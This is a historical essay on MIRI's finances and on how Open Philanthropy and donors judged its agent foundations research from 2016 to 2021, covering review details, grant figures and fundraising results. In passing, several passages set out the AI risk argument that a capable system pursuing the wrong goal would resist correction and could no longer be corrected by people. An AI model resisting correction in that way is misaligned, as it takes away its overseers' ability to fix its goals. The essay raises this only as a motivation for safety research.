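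The agent foundations grant came to about $83,000 a year, roughly one researcher's salary. MIRI expected FLI to cover only about $100,000 of its 2016 budget, or 5 per cent. The three grants totalled $336,060, about 3 per cent of what Musk and Open Philanthropy had provided. According to MIRI, the list of research priorities from the January conference drew heavily on its work. FLI evidently thought agent foundations worth supporting, but it spread its money over dozens of groups.

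In January 2016 MIRI announced that it and Russell had won a smaller grant, of $75,000, from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the money would pay for a postdoctoral researcher under Russell to work on corrigibility with LaVictoire. Working with a professor allowed MIRI to propose a defined project to a university funder, but the grant did little for MIRI's own budget.

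### Donors disagree in 2016

MIRI ran a single drive in 2016, from 16 September to 31 October. It started four days after the announcement of "Logical Induction" and soon after Open Philanthropy's first grant, of $500,000. Open Philanthropy had published its "strong reservations" about the research along with the grant.

MIRI argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the goals people give an advanced AI system will only approximate what they want, and that a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction. It said nobody knew whether such systems were 15 or 150 years away. Soares thought that only a small share of possible designs could be made safe, and that developers were unlikely to find a safe one unless they understood how their systems reasoned. MIRI therefore looked for the largest gaps in the theory of reasoning and avoided problems that universities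 and companies were likely to solve without it.

A reader named Gregory was not convinced. He could accept that MIRI might be working on the wrong problem, since it was useful for different groups to try different things, but he worried more that its output was poor whatever the problem. Open Philanthropy had asked outside academics to review the research, and one of its own staff, who had worked with MIRI before, had spent over 100 hours trying to understand it. If that person still saw little value in it, Gregory wrote, MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". It had few publications and few endorsements from the field for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year. He added that he had made much the same complaint four and a half years earlier.

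Soares replied that the reviewers had judged how hard the proofs were, while most of the difficulty lay in finding the right question. One of the proofs had taken less than a week. He admitted that he had explained the work badly and said a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer results. Gregory answered that more explanation would not change his mind, but that good papers and respect from other researchers could.

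Gregory's argument was the stronger one for small donors, who could not check whether MIRI had chosen the right questions and so needed some outside sign that it had. But people could share many of his doubts and still give. By 2016 larger sums were reaching safety research closer to mainstream AI, which was often short of suitable people. MIRI had people it wanted to hire but not enough money, so a donation there might do more even if its approach was no better. This reason for giving would weaken once larger funders eased MIRI's shortage of money.

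Four days before the deadline, the drive had raised only about $384,000. More than a third of the final total of $589,248 came in during those last four days, but the drive still ended $160,752 short of its lowest target. Donors made up the difference in November and December.

Soares had said at the start that some regular donors were giving less than usual. He wondered whether they expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI from then on, or thought it wanted them to hold back. Gregory suspected that the critical review had discouraged them. But the fall was smaller than it looked. The 2016 drive came within 7 per cent of the previous summer's record. With late gifts, the 2016 total was at least $750,000, about a fifth below the roughly $955,000 raised by the two drives of 2015.

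Gregory had also bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI. Two Open Philanthropy staff members, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, recommended MIRI that December as one of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

### Asking for money for private research, 2018 and 2019

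MIRI's 2018 drive began on 26 November, four days after it announced that most of its research would be private by default. MIRI (2018) based its targets on raising enough that year to cover the next year's ordinary budget, excluding the cost of moving to larger offices.

The new policy took away much of what small donors had used to judge MIRI. In 2016 Gregory could at least argue about particular papers, but a donor in 2018 had to rely on MIRI's record, people who knew its staff, and whatever work it still published. Agent foundations made up a good part of that published work. Abram Demski and Garrabrant had just finished "Embedded Agency", a series of illustrated essays on the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI had also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who would keep working in the open. According to Timelines, Kmett felt extra pressure to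 do good work because people might judge the whole organisation by it.

The 2018 drive raised $951,817 from 348 people, up from about 300 donors in 2017. The next drive raised $601,120, or 37 per cent less, from just over 259 people, about a quarter fewer. The average gift fell from about $2,700 to $2,300.

MIRI's review of the 2019 drive listed the private research among the possible reasons, and the timing fits. People who gave in the 2018 drive had known about the policy for less than six weeks and could still base their decision on earlier papers. A year later, they had seen little of what their money paid for. But the review also suggested other causes. Cryptocurrency prices were lower, some donors had left well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves, and others had given heavily in earlier years when MIRI said its need was urgent. There were also fewer matching offers that would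 bring in new money. In 2017, MIRI had shared a $1 million matching challenge with nine other groups (MIRI 2017).

American tax law had changed too. From 2018, a single person could deduct $12,000 from taxable income without giving anything to charity. Someone with $6,000 of other deductions who gave $6,000 every year therefore saved no tax by giving. If the same person gave $12,000 every second year instead, they could deduct $18,000 in the years they gave. A donor who did this in 2018 would have given nothing in 2019, even if their opinion of MIRI had not changed.

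MIRI also suspected that donors thought their money mattered less, and its accounts show why they might. In 2014, $2,000 covered about 18 hours of MIRI's total spending. In 2019 it covered about three, and MIRI held more than a year's spending in reserve. The drives' share of its income fell from about 60 per cent in 2015 to 13 per cent in 2019. Secrecy probably drove away some small donors, but these figures would have discouraged many of them even if MIRI had published everything.

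In November 2020 MIRI told supporters that it would not run a formal drive that year, and it did not hold another until 2025.

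## Open Philanthropy's first grant of 2016 and its doubts

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money from the Singularity Institute. Four years later he was one of three Open Philanthropy staff members behind a $500,000 grant to the institute, by then renamed MIRI. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August 2016, and MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September as its largest grant so far. Despite making the grant, Open Philanthropy doubted that the research was useful. It explained its reasoning at some length because other donors had also found MIRI hard to judge, and it expected them to want a frank assessment.

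### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) published a summary of his new views, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, on the day of MIRI's announcement. The full version is Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007. He found it interesting, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he gave this more weight than the argument itself. He assumed that any important topic has experts, and that the experts on this one must have a strong counterargument they were not bothering to state. By 2012 he believed he had probably found this counterargument in his distinction between tools, which only recommend a plan, and agents, which carry it out.

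Karnofsky then met more of the supposed experts. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends in machine learning told him that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious. The colleagues did not seem to have particular reasons for dismissing the risk. The reception of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him more. He had skimmed the book before it came out, thought it close to what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky did not find the critics' arguments compelling. None of the researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterargument did not exist.

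Progress in machine learning also made him less hopeful about tools. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, so building an agent this way may be easier than building a tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect. A person might therefore be unable to check why such a system recommends a plan.

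Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He had also become more willing to support projects that nobody can test along the way. In reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he had found more successes of this kind than he expected. One example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose simple arguments led him to oppose slavery and support equal rights for women long before most people did.

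Karnofsky had mainly changed his mind about the problem. He thought MIRI had become better run and more focused since 2012, but he did not say that its mathematics had persuaded him. His conclusion also made the mathematics harder to assess, because there was no obvious group of experts to ask. So Open Philanthropy asked outside academics how good the work was as computer science, and asked advisers who had thought about AI safety whether it would help.

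### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, did much of the work. MIRI sent them five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for more new staff and it wanted to know what they could contribute. Some of MIRI's older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, who was now advising Open Philanthropy.

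All five pieces were on agent foundations. One was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on the chain of reasoning systems they had built in the theorem prover HOL. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements such as claims about distant digits of pi. They were "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", and the result that MIRI later published as "Logical Induction".

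Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Christopher Olah of Google Brain; and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written pieces. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It got two outside reviews of each piece except Fallenstein and Kumar's, for which it could find only one suitable reviewer.

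The logical induction result had no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

The outside reviewers judged whether a paper was sound and new, and whether it improved understanding of how to reason with limited computing time. They also estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisers judged how much the work would help make AI safe. Dewey meanwhile spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

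### What the reviewers thought

Most of the reviews of the three finished papers are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got the best reviews.

Their paper concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will check its own successor in the same way, so the old version's proof depends on the logic they share being reliable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logic this powerful cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this limit by adding assumptions. To allow ten replacements, they assume that ten extremely large sets exist, one inside another, and each replacement uses up one. They also wrote software that carries out this reasoning in HOL.

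The outside reviewer believed that this was the first general-purpose system to support such a chain to any chosen depth. They estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like it immediately. They pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser called it the most impressive work they had seen from MIRI, but was "really unexcited" by it as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so thought the limits of formal proof would not affect them much.

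"Inductive Coherence" describes a procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements while respecting the logical links between them. Nobody reported an error in it, but one outside reviewer noted that its running time is doubly exponential, or roughly 2 to the power 2^n steps for an input of size n. This is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. The reviewer also suspected that a user who stopped the procedure early could never work out how far the current answer was from the final one.

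An adviser raised a related safety concern. The procedure may assign certainty to a claim it has not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the error, and an AI system that acted before that correction could be dangerous. The adviser preferred research on systems that people were already building, and cited a change to a popular learning algorithm that stops it from overestimating how good its situation is.

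"Asymptotic Convergence" is about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive later and later. It proves that a forecaster can eventually match an ideal one if the ideal one is among those it consults. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This second reviewer thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about limited computing power, and also found gaps in the central argument. Jessica Taylor later posted clarifications to fill them.

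Nate Soares answered this kind of complaint in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He argued that the existing mathematical ideals of reasoning cannot be computed and still give no guidance on mathematical conjectures, so a very slow algorithm that does give guidance was progress. MIRI was trying to find out what good reasoning would be before anyone tried to make it fast.

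### Open Philanthropy's verdict

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. They disagreed about Kosoy's draft. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. It also thought the agenda had "little potential" to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of this second judgment, and some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

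The advisers agreed most strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

In a comparison that MIRI's supporters disliked, Open Philanthropy likened the total output under review to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would get substantially more done.

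The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who decided to give to MIRI for the first time that year, found the comparison with a student's work "bemusingly unfair". He wrote in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016) that much of the achievement was stating the problems precisely, after which some of the solutions were easy. A student with a supervisor works faster partly because other people have already laid out the field. He could imagine a few of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford matching MIRI's output, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard.

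He was right about supervision. The comparison also covered only five pieces, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do, while MIRI published ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. But the reviewers did consider how MIRI had framed its problems. One of them asked why somebody who has to decide quickly should care about the particular properties that "Inductive Coherence" guarantees, and found no answer in the paper.

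Besides its doubts about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem of giving AI the right goals. Others had avoided working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, without giving examples.

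Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's distance from machine learning. Only Taylor, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience in the field, and Open Philanthropy believed that safety research would probably work best when closely tied to the newest systems. MIRI had announced a machine learning programme that May, but Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would add much in an area where others had more experience.

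### Why $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had about $2.5 million in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. He would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million.

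Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years to help it grow as fast as possible. This would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against it mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, but thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000, which it felt would "most accurately signal" that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to meet all of MIRI's needs. It expected to give similar amounts to its stronger academic grantees, though not the very strongest. It did not think MIRI's research was worth as much as theirs, but it also counted MIRI's other contributions when setting the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) adds that a large grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement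 than it intended, because it had made few grants in the field by then.

Open Philanthropy therefore did not base the amount on an estimate of what another $500,000 would achieve. It knew what $1.5 million a year would buy, but did not say how many researchers it expected the smaller grant to add.

### Reasons for giving anything

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all, and few of them depended on the papers it had reviewed. It might have misjudged the research. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when almost nobody else did, and few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If he was right, a grant could do a lot of good, because ordinary science funders were unlikely to pay for such work.

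Another reason was that Open Philanthropy thought supporting MIRI would mean more people worked carefully on safety, without drawing them away from the leading AI companies, where it guessed they would be more useful. MIRI's researchers were also unusually pessimistic, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI's research would improve. MIRI had done full-time technical work only since 2013, most of its researchers were fairly new, and MIRI's staff thought the unpublished result on logical induction was more impressive than their earlier work. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate the new machine learning research more highly than the work on agent foundations.

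Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to reward MIRI's past work. As early as 2001, MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI the right goals, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped start other projects that Open Philanthropy now funded, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Open Philanthropy had not foreseen benefits like these and thought there might be more. It also shared many of MIRI's values and knew that MIRI could use money immediately.

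Finally, part of the money was a "participation grant". GiveWell sometimes paid charities for the time they spent on its evaluations. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had spent several times as much effort as those charities usually did, and expected to ask for much more of its staff's time. It said that this reason alone would not have justified the full $500,000.

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To keep Open Philanthropy's support at that point, MIRI would probably need a clearer case for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. This put some pressure on MIRI to explain its work, but the grant was for general support and did not require MIRI to change its research.

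In its first few months, the grant mainly extended how long MIRI could operate and had little effect on how much research it did. MIRI had hoped that the grant, together with $300,000 from a donor named Blake Borgeson and continued support from others, would help it double its research team again. But in 2016 it hired fewer researchers than planned and took in about $600,000 more than it spent. Its income from other sources that year was about $1.86 million, within the $1.6–2 million it had expected without Open Philanthropy. The autumn fundraising drive was disappointing, but over the whole year the grant did not clearly displace other gifts.

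### Would real progress have looked any different?

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them. These were Soares's estimates for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both reviewers unexcited |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Easy to derive; gaps in a proof |
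| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive; few people could do it |

Soares was right that the reviewers would mostly be unimpressed. He also predicted the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored the usual ways of simplifying such problems. But he gave the most successful paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good review, and he had not expected anyone to find serious technical flaws.

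MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviews were weak evidence of whether it had. Merely predicting bad reviews would not have excused them, since people who have done poor work may also expect bad reviews.

How much a bad review should lower a donor's estimate depends on how often reviewers miss real progress. As an invented example, suppose a donor initially sees a 50 per cent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and reviewers would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if it had made none. If they would also be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time when the progress was real, a bad review should lower the donor's estimate only to 47 per cent. If they would miss real progress only half the time, the estimate should fall to 36 per cent.

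Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect something like the first case in an email that MIRI shared before the review. He argued that the methods used in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem for years will think the answer was obvious. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. This is a reasonable warning against judging research by how hard it looks, but it also left outsiders with one fewer way to notice if MIRI's ideas were simple and unimportant.

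Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously, but said it had found no convincing alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers. However, some further evidence was available.

Open Philanthropy could have asked reviewers to read "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" together. Soares counted them as a single result because he was interested in the conflict between their methods. He thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Christiano would see the pair as real progress. Most reviewers judged one paper without the other and thought it was a minor result, but one adviser who had read MIRI's blog post on the subject said the conflict between the methods might be more interesting than the paper under review.

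Open Philanthropy could also have reviewed a paper MIRI had submitted on the "grain of truth" problem, which is how agents can learn to predict one another when each must allow for the others' actual strategies, including their attempts to predict it. Soares gave the paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review, far more than any of the others, and a leading AI conference accepted it. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. A poor review of this paper would have counted against MIRI more heavily than poor reviews of the others, because MIRI's own staff expected it to do better.

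If MIRI's only difficulty was explaining itself, people who spent more time discussing the work should have come to value it. Christiano did, but he had worked with MIRI and may have started out sympathetic. Dewey also spent more time on the work but still had doubts, which is why Gregory, MIRI's critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasized them so heavily.

Soares took much of the blame for Dewey's doubts. In the comments on MIRI's appeal to donors that autumn, he wrote that Dewey had kept asking which specific failure an AI would suffer if its designers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered that he had not conveyed many of the ideas. This makes Dewey's doubts weaker evidence against the research,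 but it shows that MIRI could not yet explain the work to a well-informed, patient listener.

MIRI's researchers repeatedly failed to explain to Cotton-Barratt why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. He took this as evidence that they could be right about something before they could explain it. Still, he thought their failure to explain other ideas made those ideas somewhat less likely to be correct.

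Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board, argued in the comments on his post that this is normal in a young field. An idea starts as a vague intuition that only a few colleagues can follow, and it may take years of research to become something everyone recognises as valuable. She wanted funders to give researchers security and let them choose their own problems. Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this, but he thought MIRI put too little effort into explaining its foundations. People often discover that they don't understand something when they try to write it down clearly. Salamon accepted that many ideas turn out to be mirages, so donors still need a way to tell which ones to keep funding.

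None of these tests would have settled whether the research mattered for AI safety, because the papers could not resolve two disagreements between Soares and the advisers. They agreed that the builders of the first very capable systems would probably lack a principled understanding of how those systems reason. Unlike the advisers, Soares thought this would make it much harder to make the systems safe. He was also more hopeful that basic research could lead developers to build a different kind of system.

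The evidence of MIRI's progress soon improved. Six days after announcing the grant, MIRI announced "Logical Induction", which grew out of the two papers the reviewers had liked least. "Logical Induction" helped change Open Philanthropy's view the following year.

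## Open Philanthropy's larger grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it doubted that agent foundations would do much to make AI safe. Daniel Dewey, who was still unconvinced, explained why in more detail in July 2017. That October Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, followed by $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.70 million in 2020. Together these three grants were about 28 times the size of the 2016 grant.

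### Dewey's doubts about agent foundations

Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) is about agent foundations under another name. He and his colleagues had tried to write a detailed case for the research, but no version satisfied them or captured MIRI's views well, so he fell back on a simple one. Once some AI systems become capable enough, people will no longer be able to correct them. Designers without a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first. Dewey compared this work to basic science, which has often led to important discoveries that nobody could have predicted.

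Soares thought this was a decent summary but changed the emphasis. He was worried about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo. For example, the programming language C, designed in the early 1970s, marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that mishandle this can read or write past the end of the text, which still causes security holes decades later. Soares thought an advanced AI system with a serious flaw was more likely to fail to work, or to have wrong goals that its developers noticed but could not fix in time, than to lead straight to catastrophe.

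Dewey accepted that a badly designed system could be catastrophic. But he saw only a 20 per cent chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build safe AI, even if the research reached maturity and little other safety research took place. Once he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to 10 per cent.

One reason was that a complete theory of reasoning might not fit the systems people build. Dewey put the chance that it would fit at about 25 per cent. The best existing example of such a theory was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. Dewey had found no case in which AIXI or anything like it had helped someone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished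 machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped its theory would do much more than inspire researchers.

Soares answered that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose basic theories AI researchers use. A reader named Kaj suggested a more modest comparison to temporal logic, a language programmers can use to state exactly what should happen in a program. When several parts of a program share data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Temporal logic can specify, for example, that any part that requests the data will eventually get it. This describes only one aspect of the program, but it makes that aspect much easier to get right. Agent foundations could be useful in the same way without ever describing a whole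 AI system.

Dewey also thought that if agent foundations were very promising, more AI researchers would have taken it up. He considered whether they had ignored it because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He thought this had happened with MIRI's decision theory. The few philosophers he knew who had studied it seriously had convinced him that it was a significant advance, but it had won over few others in their profession. He doubted that the same explanation applied to AI researchers, because they had taken up other problems MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility. He did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind.

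### The alternative Dewey preferred

Dewey's estimate fell from 20 to 10 per cent because he saw a better option, based largely on Paul Christiano's work. Developers could train an AI system on human examples and feedback until it reasoned in ways that people approved of. Even a vague understanding of human values would be enough for the system to know that the user does not want to die. A system that understood this much would ask what to do and accept correction, which would improve its understanding. Developers could also train it to check with people whenever a situation was unfamiliar.

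Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that this kind of research was more promising. If that left a 25 per cent chance that agent foundations would still be needed, multiplying by his earlier 20 per cent would give 5 per cent. He did not explain why he chose 10 per cent instead. One likely reason is his respect for MIRI's researchers. He wrote that their optimism raised the lowest estimate he was willing to make.

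Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thought the comparison was premature because critics had examined MIRI's approach for years, while Christiano was almost the only person working on his approach. Many of its problems might still be undiscovered. Dai gave one example: if people forbid their AI system to use some powerful but dangerous technique, a rival whose system uses it may get ahead. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code for them, and that MIRI's approach would eventually run into many of the same difficulties.

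Developers have since trained the leading language models on human examples and feedback, so Dewey was right about which kind of research would fit the systems people built. This doesn't settle whether such training will be enough to make much more capable systems safe, and Dai's warning about that still applies.

Dai also noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Open Philanthropy had also recently made a grant to OpenAI, where two of its regular advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked, and it did not seem to have used similarly sceptical advisers for that grant. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the four, agreed that the published explanation of the OpenAI grant did not look good. But he could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who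 had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Dai listed several people who might have served, three of whom had since joined MIRI, which shows how hard it was to find a reviewer who understood agent foundations but had no stake in it.

### How much funding the doubts justified

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both AI and its risks. Agent foundations was less useful for this because few AI researchers were interested in it. But other funders were likely to neglect it for the same reason, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if the research turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, whereas supporting other safety research usually took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

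Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people would find out if he had underestimated it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

A reader named Eli suspected that Dewey would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice as large. Eli thought that if a subject had a 10 per cent chance of being essential to avoiding disaster, everyone able to work on it should be employed to do so. Dewey's only argument for MIRI's existing size was that, as far as he knew, its staff did not think they were too few to make steady progress. That is a reason not to shrink MIRI, but only a weak reason not to expand it.

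### One very favourable review

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for increasing support sooner than expected. The more important was that a machine learning researcher had assessed "Logical Induction" very favourably. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but described them as interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by the field generally and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research.

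The review addressed Dewey's objection that MIRI lacked strong advocates. It was weaker evidence that developers could use the theory, and no evidence against training AI on human feedback. One favourable opinion is weak support for $3.75 million, because a funder that asks enough people will probably find someone who likes the work. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognised this, saying that it would not normally make such a grant because of one review, but that it also still valued MIRI's careful thinking about AI risk, its unusual perspective and its past work.

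Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had by then made several more AI safety grants, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like a strong endorsement.

Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical of the research on balance, after weighing its advisers' opinions and arguments. It made the grant anyway because it now had a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Suppose one project has a 60 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 1, and another has a 10 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10. The second will probably achieve nothing, but its expected value is 1, against 0.6 for the first. Open Philanthropy also considered how different MIRI's work was from other safety research. If most researchers share a mistaken assumption, their projects may all fail, and a project that does not depend on that assumption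 becomes more valuable.

In 2010 Karnofsky had refused to support the institute on the basis of a tiny, unexplained chance of an enormous benefit. The argument in 2017 was better because Dewey's estimate of 10 per cent was not tiny and he explained how he reached it. But Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how much safer AI would become if the research succeeded, so outsiders could not check whether the possible benefit justified the cost.

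The favourable review most likely decided Gregory's $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would be more positive. Gregory conceded that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had thought. He had said in 2016 that respect from other researchers could change his mind, and Open Philanthropy now had an example of such respect. But Shulman could win even if Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced, because the previous assessment had been very critical and the next one only had to be better.

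By the time the grant arrived, MIRI was already moving its main effort away from the kind of mathematics that had impressed the reviewer.

### Paying about half the budget

The 2017 grant was calculated as half of what MIRI estimated it could usefully spend. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of about $2.5 million a year for 2018 to 2020, so the grant came to $1.25 million a year, or $3.75 million over three years.

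Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, because an organisation that depends too heavily on one funder is in trouble if that funder leaves. MIRI added that the limit helped funders coordinate and grantees stay independent.

Open Philanthropy therefore agreed to the grant on condition that MIRI could raise the other half of its budget elsewhere, and it was open to giving more if other donors did too. For example, if MIRI had wanted to spend $3.5 million a year, Open Philanthropy's rule would have let it pay up to $1.75 million, but only if others gave the rest. Open Philanthropy would also have had to agree that the extra spending was worthwhile, so a small donor could not count on it to match each gift.

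A budget of $2.5 million was only 18 per cent more than MIRI spent in 2017, so the grant at first fitted Dewey's view that MIRI was about the right size. Large cryptocurrency gifts soon allowed MIRI to hire much faster, and by 2019 it was spending $6.05 million a year. Open Philanthropy increased its own grants as MIRI grew. Its rule was to pay about half, so gifts from more enthusiastic donors allowed it to give more while it was still sceptical.

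### The grants of 2019 and 2020

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a two-year grant of $2,112,500, on top of the payments still due from 2017. MIRI (2019) calculated that this would raise Open Philanthropy's yearly support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. The 2018 figure included $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $540,000, which brought the new grant to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy expected the money to support research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

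The 2020 grant was for $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI was also due to receive $1,056,250 that year, the second half of the original 2019 grant. Together these come to exactly $8.76 million, or $4.38 million a year. The round total suggests that Open Philanthropy chose a yearly figure and then subtracted what it already owed. MIRI said the total was roughly 60 per cent of its planned budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies that it planned to spend about $7.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half the budget would have been $3.65 million a year. It exceeded that by about $0.7 million a year and did not explain why.

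The table compares Open Philanthropy's payments with MIRI's spending, in millions of dollars. The payments follow the schedules MIRI announced. The table places the $540,000 increase in 2019 because MIRI did not count it among the payments due in 2020.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's payments | MIRI's spending | Payments as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 28% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 2.12 | 59% |
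| 2018 | 1.40 | 3.66 | 38% |
| 2019 | 2.85 | 6.05 | 47% |
| 2020 | 4.38 | 7.72 | 57% |
| 2021 | 4.38 | 6.81 | 64% |

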